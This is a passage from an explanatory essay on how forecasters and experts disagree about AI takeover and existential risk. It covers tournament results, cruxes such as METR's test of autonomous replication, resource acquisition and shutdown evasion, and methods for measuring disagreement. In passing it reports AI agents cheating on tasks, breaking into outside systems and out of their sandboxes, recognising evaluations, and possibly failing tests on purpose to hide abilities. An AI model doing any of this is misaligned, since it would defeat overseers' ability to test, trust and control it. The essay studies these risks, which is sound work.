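Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked some of the same people to suppose that AI could cheaply replace human labour by 2070. The superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was then 1%, up from 0.225% for extinction caused by AI, and the experts' was 6%, up from 2%. So the experts went from being about nine times as worried to six times as worried. (The comparison is rough, because the follow-up question didn't say that AI had to cause the extinction.)

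#### Why so few people changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a psychological explanation. They say the result would be puzzling if the participants were ideal reasoners, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody can check their forecasts for decades. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

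This is some evidence that the worried side was less careful with distant questions, but it isn't conclusive. Someone who expects AI to be harmless for a few years and then very dangerous would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. The sceptics didn't have to worry about being proved wrong about 2100 either.

Several participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one said he had often changed his mind in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread. Another waited more than a week for replies and by then had forgotten his own reasoning. He also never got to know his team, whose dozen members mostly used anonymous usernames. A commenter also noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the end of the world.

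The numbers themselves may also be unreliable. When the institute surveyed members of the public, those who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. Those who gave it as "1 in" some number, after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, had a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. An employee of the institute thought the way the question was asked had affected the tournament's participants less, because the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousandth as large would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

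### Scoring the first answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but that both had underestimated progress in AI.

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, experts had given what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

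So the more worried group made the smaller mistake about AI. This is a reason to put less trust in the superforecasters' expectations of slow progress, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a very capable AI could take over. A person can be quite wrong about when a machine will win a gold medal in mathematics and still be right about whether it could run a chip factory.

The institute also compared how well people did on the 38 questions with how worried they were about the long run, and the correlations were all close to zero. The questions covered hydrogen prices and carbon capture as well as AI, and both groups had expected too much of climate technology. Individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule like that will do well in most years, but it can't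 predict something that has never happened before.

More of the questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

### Eleven against eleven

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and more work for each. This was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

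The participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, and had to summarise that person's view during the call. They proposed about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change somebody's estimate. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant.

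Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two groups' final forecasts didn't overlap, as the highest among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

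Not all of this small movement came from the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously. One had learned more about how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Another thought an AI takeover was no less likely than before, but had decided that some of the takeovers he feared would not be existential catastrophes.

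The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so these medians are not a survey of expert opinion. All the sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the earlier tournament, and the institute expected everyone in the other group to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%.

#### Four explanations

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

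1. The two groups hadn't engaged enough or didn't understand each other's arguments.
2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things to happen in the longer term.
4. They had different views of the world in general, not just of AI.

In 2023 the sceptics hardly changed their minds, even after they had read a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, questioned specialists in AI risk, and learned to summarise the other side's case well. Scott Alexander had suggested that many people in the 2022 tournament were new to the arguments about extinction and hadn't had time to absorb them. The institute calls the 2023 result moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the explanation for the disagreement, and a few more essays seem unlikely to have changed that result.

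Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would have closed only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

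The groups' longer-term expectations explained much more of their disagreement. Both thought that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But when the institute asked for the year in which AI would replace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens", the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

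This is probably the most useful result for the question of takeover. The sceptics didn't deny that AI would become very capable, but they expected a gap of centuries between machines that think better than people at most things and machines that run the world. Some said that an AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would remain that only people could do. These are objections to step 2, the move from computers to physical power. The institute still lists the reasons for the gap as a question for further research.

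The 2045 and 2450 dates aren't forecasts of a takeover, though, because humans might hand over control willingly, or AI might have the power and use it as people wished. One reader pointed out that the question might also cover a world in which people followed the advice of AIs that served them well.

The groups also disagreed about whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI. That doesn't fully explain their dispute, because they also differed about disasters that would leave many survivors. The concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32%. The sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe.

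The two groups' forecasts were much closer when they looked a thousand years ahead. The institute asked about a set of very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause at least one of them at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years, so these numbers are best read as a sign that the sceptics didn't think AI was harmless.

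#### How far to trust a long argument

Some of the disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Hanson and Yudkowsky had also disagreed about which part of the past to use as a guide.

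The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for prediction, but said they would change their estimates if somebody demonstrated dangerous abilities in real systems.

The sceptics are right that long arguments are riskier than they look, but a rule against long arguments would also count against many of their own. An argument that humans will stay in control, for example, may depend on people noticing the danger in time, agreeing about what to do, and still having the means to do it. The sceptics really relied on a presumption that things will go on much as before. That presumption is reasonable in most fields, but it made them too slow to expect the mathematics medal.

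The journal *Risk Analysis* published an account of the project in 2025. The article's subtitle mentions only the limits of adversarial collaboration, whereas the institute's earlier report was meant to explore both "the potential and pitfalls" of the method.

Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear winner. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in these collaborations and found that about 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Most of those scholars could at least run an experiment together, which the people arguing about 2100 couldn't do.

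### What experts said in 2026

The institute now also regularly surveys AI scientists, people in the industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey shows how their opinions change, though it doesn't ask them to persuade one another.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040. It used a scale from Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved in nine months without any organised debate, presumably because both had been watching the same progress in AI. But the question was only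 about AI's importance, and people who agree that AI will matter as much as electricity can still disagree about whether it could seize power.

In the next survey, which closed on June 10, 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median estimates of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progressed slowly up to 2030. If it progressed rapidly, the medians were 1%, 5% and 10% for the same years.

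In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The fivefold difference by 2100 shows that experts think capability matters a lot, but it doesn't distinguish the effect of an AI that can only think and communicate from that of one that also has capable robots. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress would leave less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity.

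An earlier wave of the survey shows how easily results like these can be misread. The institute had asked people what *percentage of the panel* would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who was certain that 23% of the panel would call progress rapid, whatever happened, would answer 23% even if they thought there was no chance of rapid progress.

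After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its wording. The correction doesn't show how many people had already misread the question, though at least one superforecaster admitted that he had. Critics also complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, and that there was no slower one to choose. The 2026 questions about catastrophe don't have the wording problem, because people were asked directly for the chance of a catastrophe in each scenario. The lack of a slower scenario may still matter, since people who expect less progress had none that matched their view.

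No tournament or survey described here included a question about whether an AI with only a network link could take over. A forecast for catastrophe doesn't establish whether the forecaster accepts Yudkowsky's claim, because an AI could take over without killing 10% of humanity, or cause that many deaths by accident without taking over.

### Taking the arguments apart

Bringing opponents together is slow and expensive, but people have already argued about AI in public for thousands of hours. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze some of those arguments. They worked from almost all of the first 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, in which Fridman interviews scientists, executives and other guests for hours at a time.

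The models first summarised what each guest had said about the effects of AI. They then broke each guest's case into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. They sorted the premises into five kinds: facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and judgements about what is good or bad. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

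Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The models paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same person, and classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. They then searched the contradictory pairs for *root* disagreements, which wouldn't disappear if the two people settled some other point first.

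| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Claims about causes and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements but well under half of the premises, so they were more controversial than other kinds of premise. Guests talked about facts more than anything else but disagreed about them relatively little. They also rarely disagreed about values, which is unsurprising because hardly anyone favours human extinction.

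A comparison between Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy fits this pattern. The models found three root disagreements: whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AIs could stop rogue ones before the damage became permanent, and whether people's past success in developing countermeasures is relevant to a disaster that allows no second try. The first two bear directly on step 3, in which an AI has to prevail over people and other AIs.

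Podcast guests aren't a random sample, and the reasons they give an interviewer may not be the ones that convinced them. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. That is a good result for extraction, but the check didn't cover how well the models identified the root disagreements.

Across all the AI topics, pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones had 5.47. If those figures are typical, sceptics who distrust the other side's arguments because they are long are relying on arguments almost as long.

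#### Andreessen's objection

Marc Andreessen and Yudkowsky appeared in separate episodes, so neither was answering the other. Andreessen had two main objections to arguments for existential risk. He said they yield no testable predictions, so they are closer to religion than to science. He also said they are self-contradictory, because they require an AI clever enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule sends it off course.

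Yudkowsky had described a specific sequence of events in which an AI escaped its developers' control. In the models, the two root disagreements were therefore whether such arguments contain anything testable and whether they are coherent. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two men disagree about what counts as evidence as well as about what will happen.

Andreessen is right that nobody can test a claim about superintelligence directly until there is one, and by then it might be too late. His criticism is also fair when applied to anyone who treats each reassuring result as irrelevant and each alarming one as confirmation. But people can already test parts of the claim, such as whether AI can earn money, deceive people or stay hidden, and the results could support or weaken it. In the 2023 project, both concerned and sceptical participants named observations that would change their estimates,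 though usually not by much. Andreessen's own prediction that AI will remain a tool under human control is also hard to test before a superintelligence exists.

The charge of contradiction is weaker, because being very good at reaching a goal is different from having the goal somebody intended. A chess program can beat the world champion without evaluating whether winning at chess is worthwhile, and this involves no contradiction. Whether a superintelligence would pursue a goal its makers didn't intend is still an open question, but it concerns the system's motives rather than its ability.

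Yudkowsky's sequence of events doesn't really answer Andreessen's charge either. It describes how an AI might get free, while Andreessen was complaining about the combination of great ability and foolish goals. The models paired the two arguments as a disagreement about coherence, but in person Andreessen might have said that Yudkowsky had missed his point. Koçak and colleagues warn that their comparisons don't necessarily show what would happen in a real exchange.

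Their method also has no separate category for disagreements about what counts as good evidence. If Hanson and Yudkowsky, the two groups of 2023, and Andreessen and Yudkowsky all disagreed partly about that, such disagreements may be more common on the podcast than the table suggests.

### Agreement about what to do

The people in these projects agreed more about what to do than about the probabilities. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts in the tournament both gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different existential risks. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as one from AI, so they may have felt that work on AI was short of money and people.

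Several of the 2023 sceptics also objected to the idea that they weren't worried. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. Another said that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity the same way they would to a 25% chance. By that reasoning, the two groups could have discussed what governments should do without first agreeing on the probability.

The concerned group mostly wanted to know whether researchers would learn to make AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics wanted to know whether AI would try to gain power and whether anyone would develop new lethal technologies. Often, an answer that would reassure or alarm one group would have little effect on the other. But people in both groups said they would learn a lot from finding out that others on their own side had changed their minds.

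## Which evidence could change minds

People who say that some piece of evidence would "completely change my mind" rarely say by how much, or how likely they think that evidence is to turn up. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for both numbers in the 2023 adversarial collaboration so they could calculate the value of each crux.

### Measuring a crux

The calculation starts from a rule of consistency. Your estimate now must equal the average of the estimates you expect to hold once you know the answer, weighted by how likely you think each answer is:

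*P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)*

U is the ultimate question, which in 2023 was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. C means that the crux comes true. If you put the chance of catastrophe at 25% today but expect to put it at 30% whether or not the crux comes true, your estimate should already be 30%.

Rosenberg and colleagues give two illustrations, each with a crux that has a 20% chance of coming true. In one, a concerned person starts at 25% and would drop to 6.2% if the crux came true, or rise to 29.7% if it didn't:

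*0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%*

In the other, a sceptic starts at 1% and would rise to 3.37% or drop to 0.41%:

*0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 0.67% + 0.33% = 1%*

In both cases, the unlikely answer causes the larger change. The rule also limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their mind. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that it will end up above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

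A crux's *value of information* is how much the answer would improve a person's forecast on average, judged by that person's own estimates:

*VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))*

*D(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))*

D measures how much accuracy you would lose by keeping the old estimate *q* when you should believe *p*. It uses logarithms because a small change can matter a lot near zero. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk, while going from 15% to 18% raises it by only a fifth.

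With logarithms to base 10, the concerned person's crux is worth about 0.0127 and the sceptic's about 0.0023. The best possible crux would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. It would be worth 0.244 to the concerned person and 0.024 to the sceptic, who has less uncertainty to remove. So the concerned person's crux is about 5% as good as the best possible one, and the sceptic's is about 9.5%. At least half of the people in each group had a question on their list that was about as good as the crux given here for their group.

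An event that would greatly change someone's estimate can still have a low value of information if they think it's unlikely. The typical sceptic said that two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first, would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, but gave such disasters only a 0.25% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags", and those that would lower estimates "green flags". For example, the typical sceptic and the typical concerned participant both gave a 5% chance that most people who had thought carefully about the problem would agree on a theoretical way to make AI do what people intend. That would lower the concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2% and leave the sceptic's unchanged.

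The *value of discrimination* measures how much an answer would bring two people together:

*VOD = gap now − (w × gap if C + (1 − w) × gap if not C)*

The gap between estimates *a* and *b* is D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*), and *w* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux, found by taking the geometric mean of their odds and converting it back to a probability. They can expect to disagree less once they know the answer if the result is positive, and more if it is negative.

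Settling some cruxes widens the disagreement. The worst example in the project was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the danger by 2030. One concerned participant, called Riley in the report, would go from 30% to 15% if that happened and to about 34% if it didn't. A sceptic called Claire would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Since Claire thought the researchers almost certainly wouldn't change their minds, the most likely result was that Riley would become a little more worried and the gap between them would grow.

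### The strongest shared crux

The crux that did most to bring the groups together was about METR, then called ARC Evals. It was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, if you count a quick version and a more careful version together. The careful version asks whether, by December 31, 2030, METR or a project with similar aims will conclude that the most advanced AI models can do three things:

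1. devise effective strategies for autonomous replication;
2. effectively acquire resources;
3. successfully evade being deactivated when operating "in the wild".

According to the notes, the plans must also be detailed enough to carry out without direct human help, and the models must gather what they need by themselves. "In the wild" means outside a controlled environment. The evidence must come from the real world or from tests that closely resemble it, and the evaluating group sets its own standard for what counts as effective. The table compares these terms with what was public by December 2026.

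| Requirement | Public evidence by December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Workable plans for replication | METR thought agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment | Partly |
| Acquiring resources | Agents had broken into outside computers, but none is known to have supported itself | Partly |
| Evading shutdown in the wild | METR found that agents inside AI companies couldn't withstand a determined shutdown effort | No |
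| A finding by METR or a similar group that all three hold | None | No |

The question is therefore unresolved, with four years to go. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) sorts the year's incidents into types and reaches a similar view. AI agents have broken into other people's systems and have also broken out of the systems they were meant to stay in, but a full escape "remains hypothetical".

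The third requirement is the furthest from being met, though the evidence on it is indirect because METR assessed agents inside AI companies, while the crux is about agents that have escaped human control.

The assessment also had limits. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any of the four companies could have left the exercise without the public hearing about it, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. But the crux depends on what an evaluator publishes, and an AI might have all three abilities before anyone could say so.

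In 2023 the typical sceptic gave the crux a 1% chance of coming true by 2030, and the typical concerned participant gave it 25%. The sceptics' figure already looks too low, because models had met much of the first two requirements by 2026. The third may still turn out to be much harder.

### Why it would close only about 5% of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with the middle pair in their ranking, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

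| | Chance of the crux | Estimate now | If it comes true | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

The compromise probability for the crux is about 22%. The pair's disagreement would shrink by an average of 5.35% on the logarithmic scale, and from 22.7 to about 21.7 in percentage points, a reduction of a little under 5%.

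If the crux came true, Blake and Yael would be further apart than before, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly move. If it failed, they would get closer, but only because Yael would become less worried. By the rule of consistency, Yael can't expect her own estimate to rise or fall on average, so by her probabilities the gap wouldn't shrink on average. By Blake's, it would shrink by nearly two points, because he gives the crux a higher chance of failing than she does. Nearly all of the 5% comes from their disagreement about how likely the crux is.

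The typical sceptic would have moved more than Blake, from 0.1% to 1%. That is a tenfold increase but less than one percentage point, and they thought such a change was very unlikely.

A sceptic called James said a positive finding might not mean much, because the AI might barely have the three abilities and might never use them to hurt anyone, and because the discovery would probably lead people to improve their safeguards. Some concerned participants also thought the finding could be reassuring, because it would mean the tests had worked in time. Others thought it would show dangerous AI was arriving sooner.

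No single question would probably do much better. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Seventy years also separate 2030 from 2100. Several answers together might narrow the disagreement more, but nobody asked the participants how they would respond to combinations.

#### Do people know what would change their minds?

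All these calculations assume that people can predict their own reactions. Another 2023 crux was whether AI would solve one of a small set of famous mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. Neither group expected to learn much from the answer, and the typical sceptic expected to learn nothing.

An AI appears to have already solved one of the problems on the list. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that a computer verified the result. The participants in 2023 expected such a result to barely change their minds. Yet a run of mathematical results by AI helped to change Paul Christiano's mind this year about how soon the danger might come. He wasn't a participant, but he was one of the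 five researchers in the question that pushed Riley's and Claire's views apart. People may be poor judges of what will change their minds, especially when they spend only ten minutes on the question, as the participants did here.

People on either side who would change their minds after a result might not want to say so beforehand, because their opponents could hold them to it.

### Which step does the evidence bear on?

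The 2023 cruxes were about existential catastrophe. For the narrower claim about an internet connection, it helps to sort evidence by which of the three steps it is about. The table lists results that should surprise each side, none of which has happened as far as is publicly known.

| Kind of evidence | Main step | Would surprise a sceptic | Would surprise a believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | 1 | In a supervised trial, an AI runs a business for a year and pays for its own computers | Several new generations of models get no better at strategy or stealth |
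| Real incidents | 1 and 3 | Agents keep outside computers for months while the owners try to remove them | Much stronger agents get loose repeatedly, and people stop them within hours every time |
| Persuasion trials | 1 | People make costly sacrifices for an AI, and go on making them for weeks | Much stronger models are no better than today's at changing what people do |
| Physical-science results | 2 | A factory makes and repairs its own machines with no human labour | A careful study finds that an independent chip industry would take decades to build at any level of intelligence |
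| Table-top exercises | 3 | Experienced officials who know about a hostile AI can't agree to shut it down | Officials with ordinary information find and isolate it every time |
| Historical cases | 3 | A full count shows that small groups of outsiders often seized power without better weapons | The same count shows that nearly all of them failed |

Capability tests are the easiest kind of evidence to repeat, so they are good for tracking trends. But they can overstate or understate what an AI can do. METR found that the agent had cheated in some apparently successful runs of long tasks, so evaluators need to check passes as carefully as failures.

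Known incidents are more realistic than tests, but they are a biased sample because they include only the agents that somebody caught. If an agent had kept control of a stranger's computer for a year without anyone noticing, it wouldn't be in the record, so the lack of such cases is weaker evidence than it looks. For the same reason, a sceptic can't fairly treat every caught agent as proof that people always catch them, nor can a believer count undiscovered agents as evidence.

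A persuasion trial would probably change sceptics' minds more than believers'. Even if an AI turned out to be no more persuasive than a good salesman, it could hire people, so step 1 would still hold. But many sceptics doubt that messages on a screen could get anyone to do anything important, and a trial that measured what people did would test that directly.

Evidence on step 2 is the scarcest and may be the most valuable. The sceptics of 2023 expected centuries to pass between AI that outthinks people and AI that runs the world, and more evidence that AI is clever won't shorten that forecast much. A factory that ran itself might shorten it, and so might a good estimate of how small an industry could be and still make everything it needs.

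In a table-top exercise, people play governments, companies and AIs, and an umpire decides what happens when they act. The AI Futures Project ran exercises like this while preparing "AI 2027". These exercises can expose human problems that would exist however clever the AI was, such as two agencies each assuming that the other has the authority to switch something off. They can't show whether a superintelligence would win, because a human has to play it, and anyone who doubts the umpire's rulings will doubt the result.

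Historical evidence would be much stronger if people chose a region and a century first and then counted every attempt at conquest, instead of starting with famous conquerors such as Cortés and Pizarro. Even a perfect count wouldn't provide any evidence about step 2, since every conqueror in it relied on human labour.

### A claim about systems that don't exist

Suppose that today's best model fails a test of stealth. A sceptic might take this as a point against the takeover claim, while a believer replies that the claim was never about today's models. The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows who is right:

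*new odds = old odds × P(result if the claim is true) ÷ P(result if the claim is false)*

A believer might say that today's model had a 95% chance of failing if the claim is true and a 99% chance if it is false. Someone who started at 50% should then drop only to about 49%. Ten failures like this wouldn't count ten times as much, because most would have the same cause, a model that isn't strong enough yet.

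A complete success would be decisive, but it would also be the disaster, and nobody would be in a position to publish the results.

People can still test parts of the takeover argument separately, as engineers do with nuclear power stations. Engineers test a station's pumps, valves and concrete and calculate how the whole would behave in a meltdown, so they don't have to cause one to find out whether the station would survive. The calculation can be wrong, since parts sometimes fail together in ways nobody expected, but it's far better than a guess.

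The engineers know the range of pressures and temperatures they have to allow for, and they can usually test a valve across that range. The comparison is limited because nobody can test across the range of possible intelligence, so any conclusion about a superintelligence requires extrapolation.

Trends help settle this disagreement more than single results. If each new model earns more money than the last, greater ability evidently helps with earning money, and the believer has a reason to expect a superintelligence to be very good at it. If models stop getting better at persuasion for several generations while their other abilities keep improving, the sceptic has evidence of a limit. A limit for models like today's might not apply to a very different kind of AI, but a believer who expects that it won't should have to explain why.

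Researchers can also study the effect of a gap in ability by setting a stronger model against overseers that run on a weaker one, in a sealed-off simulation, and measuring how the result changes as the gap grows. This doesn't require a superintelligence. It wouldn't settle the matter, because humans aren't simply weaker AIs, but it would replace some of the guesswork about how much a lead in ability helps.

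Other parts of the argument can be tested without any AI. Experts could work out now, for example, how long a country's hospitals could run without their computers, how many people it takes to keep a power station going for a year, and what those people do that a machine can't. The answers bear on steps 2 and 3 regardless of when, or whether, superintelligence arrives.

Testing may become harder as models improve. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that AIs increasingly understand when people are evaluating them, so their behaviour in tests "will soon provide almost no evidence" about what they will do in new situations. He was talking mainly about whether an AI would misbehave, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently scored reasonably well on tests for misbehaviour. Ability is somewhat easier to test because a model can't fake a correct proof, though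 it could hide an ability by failing on purpose. If Kokotajlo is right, reassuring results will become less informative when people most want them, but alarming results will still be informative.

Sceptics may object, with some justification, that this is very convenient for the other side. If failures mean little now because the models are weak, and will mean little later because the models are cunning, believers never have to change their minds. They can address this by saying in advance what would reassure them, as the concerned participants did in 2023. If 2030 passes without METR's finding, the typical concerned participant will lower their estimate from 25% to 22.78%, a small change but one that others can check.

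### A procedure for two people who disagree

Two people who want to get further than "it would find a way" and "people would stop it" could do the following:

1. **Fix the AI and the link.** Agree on how capable the AI is, how many copies run, what the connection can carry, and what other AIs exist.
2. **Find the first step they dispute.** Each gives a probability for every step, supposing that the earlier ones have succeeded.
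3. **Say in advance what would move them.** They choose an observation about that step and write down their estimates for each answer.
4. **Record everything, and choose a judge.** They agree on a date and on who will decide whether the thing has happened.

It matters who judges, because people with the same information can disagree about whether something has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

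Imagine that Ruth manages a warehouse and thinks the takeover story is silly, while her brother Colin writes software and thinks it is all too likely. They agree to discuss whether an AI that is trying to take over the world would succeed within ten years. The AI is better than the best human expert at any job done on a computer. Its 1,000 copies run on rented machines and share one 10-megabit internet connection. Everyone else's AIs are a year behind it, and the world has as many robots as it has today.

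| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80% | 5% | 50% | 2% |
| Colin | 90% | 70% | 80% | 50% |

Ruth and Colin have mostly argued about step 1, whether an AI could trick people into helping it. That argument could do little to settle their disagreement, since the table shows that they nearly agree about that step. If Ruth adopted Colin's figure for step 1 alone, her total would rise from 2% to 2.25%. Adopting only his figure for step 3 would raise it to 3.2%, and adopting only his figure for step 2 would raise it to 28%.

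So they look for a crux about physical work. Ruth knows how often conveyor belts jam, and she says she would be impressed by a large factory that ran for 90 days without anyone touching anything, even for repairs. They set a deadline of the end of 2028 and ask a friend who inspects factories to be the judge. Ruth puts the chance at 10%, and Colin puts it at 50%.

| | Step 2 now | If it happens | If it doesn't | Total if it happens | Total if it doesn't |
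|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5% | 23% | 3% | 9.2% | 1.2% |
| Colin | 70% | 80% | 60% | 58% | 43% |

Both sets of numbers obey the rule of consistency. For Ruth, 0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 3% = 5%, and for Colin, 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%. (Ruth first wrote 40% in place of 23%. Colin pointed out that she would then have to start at nearly 7%, and she changed it.)

By the measure that Rosenberg and colleagues used, the answer should remove about 14% of Ruth and Colin's disagreement, nearly three times as much as the METR question would remove for Blake and Yael. Ruth and Colin are invented, though, which makes a high figure easy to get. They would still be a long way apart in 2029. If the factory never appears, Colin may be tempted to say that it was a bad test all along, but Ruth will have a written record of his 60%.
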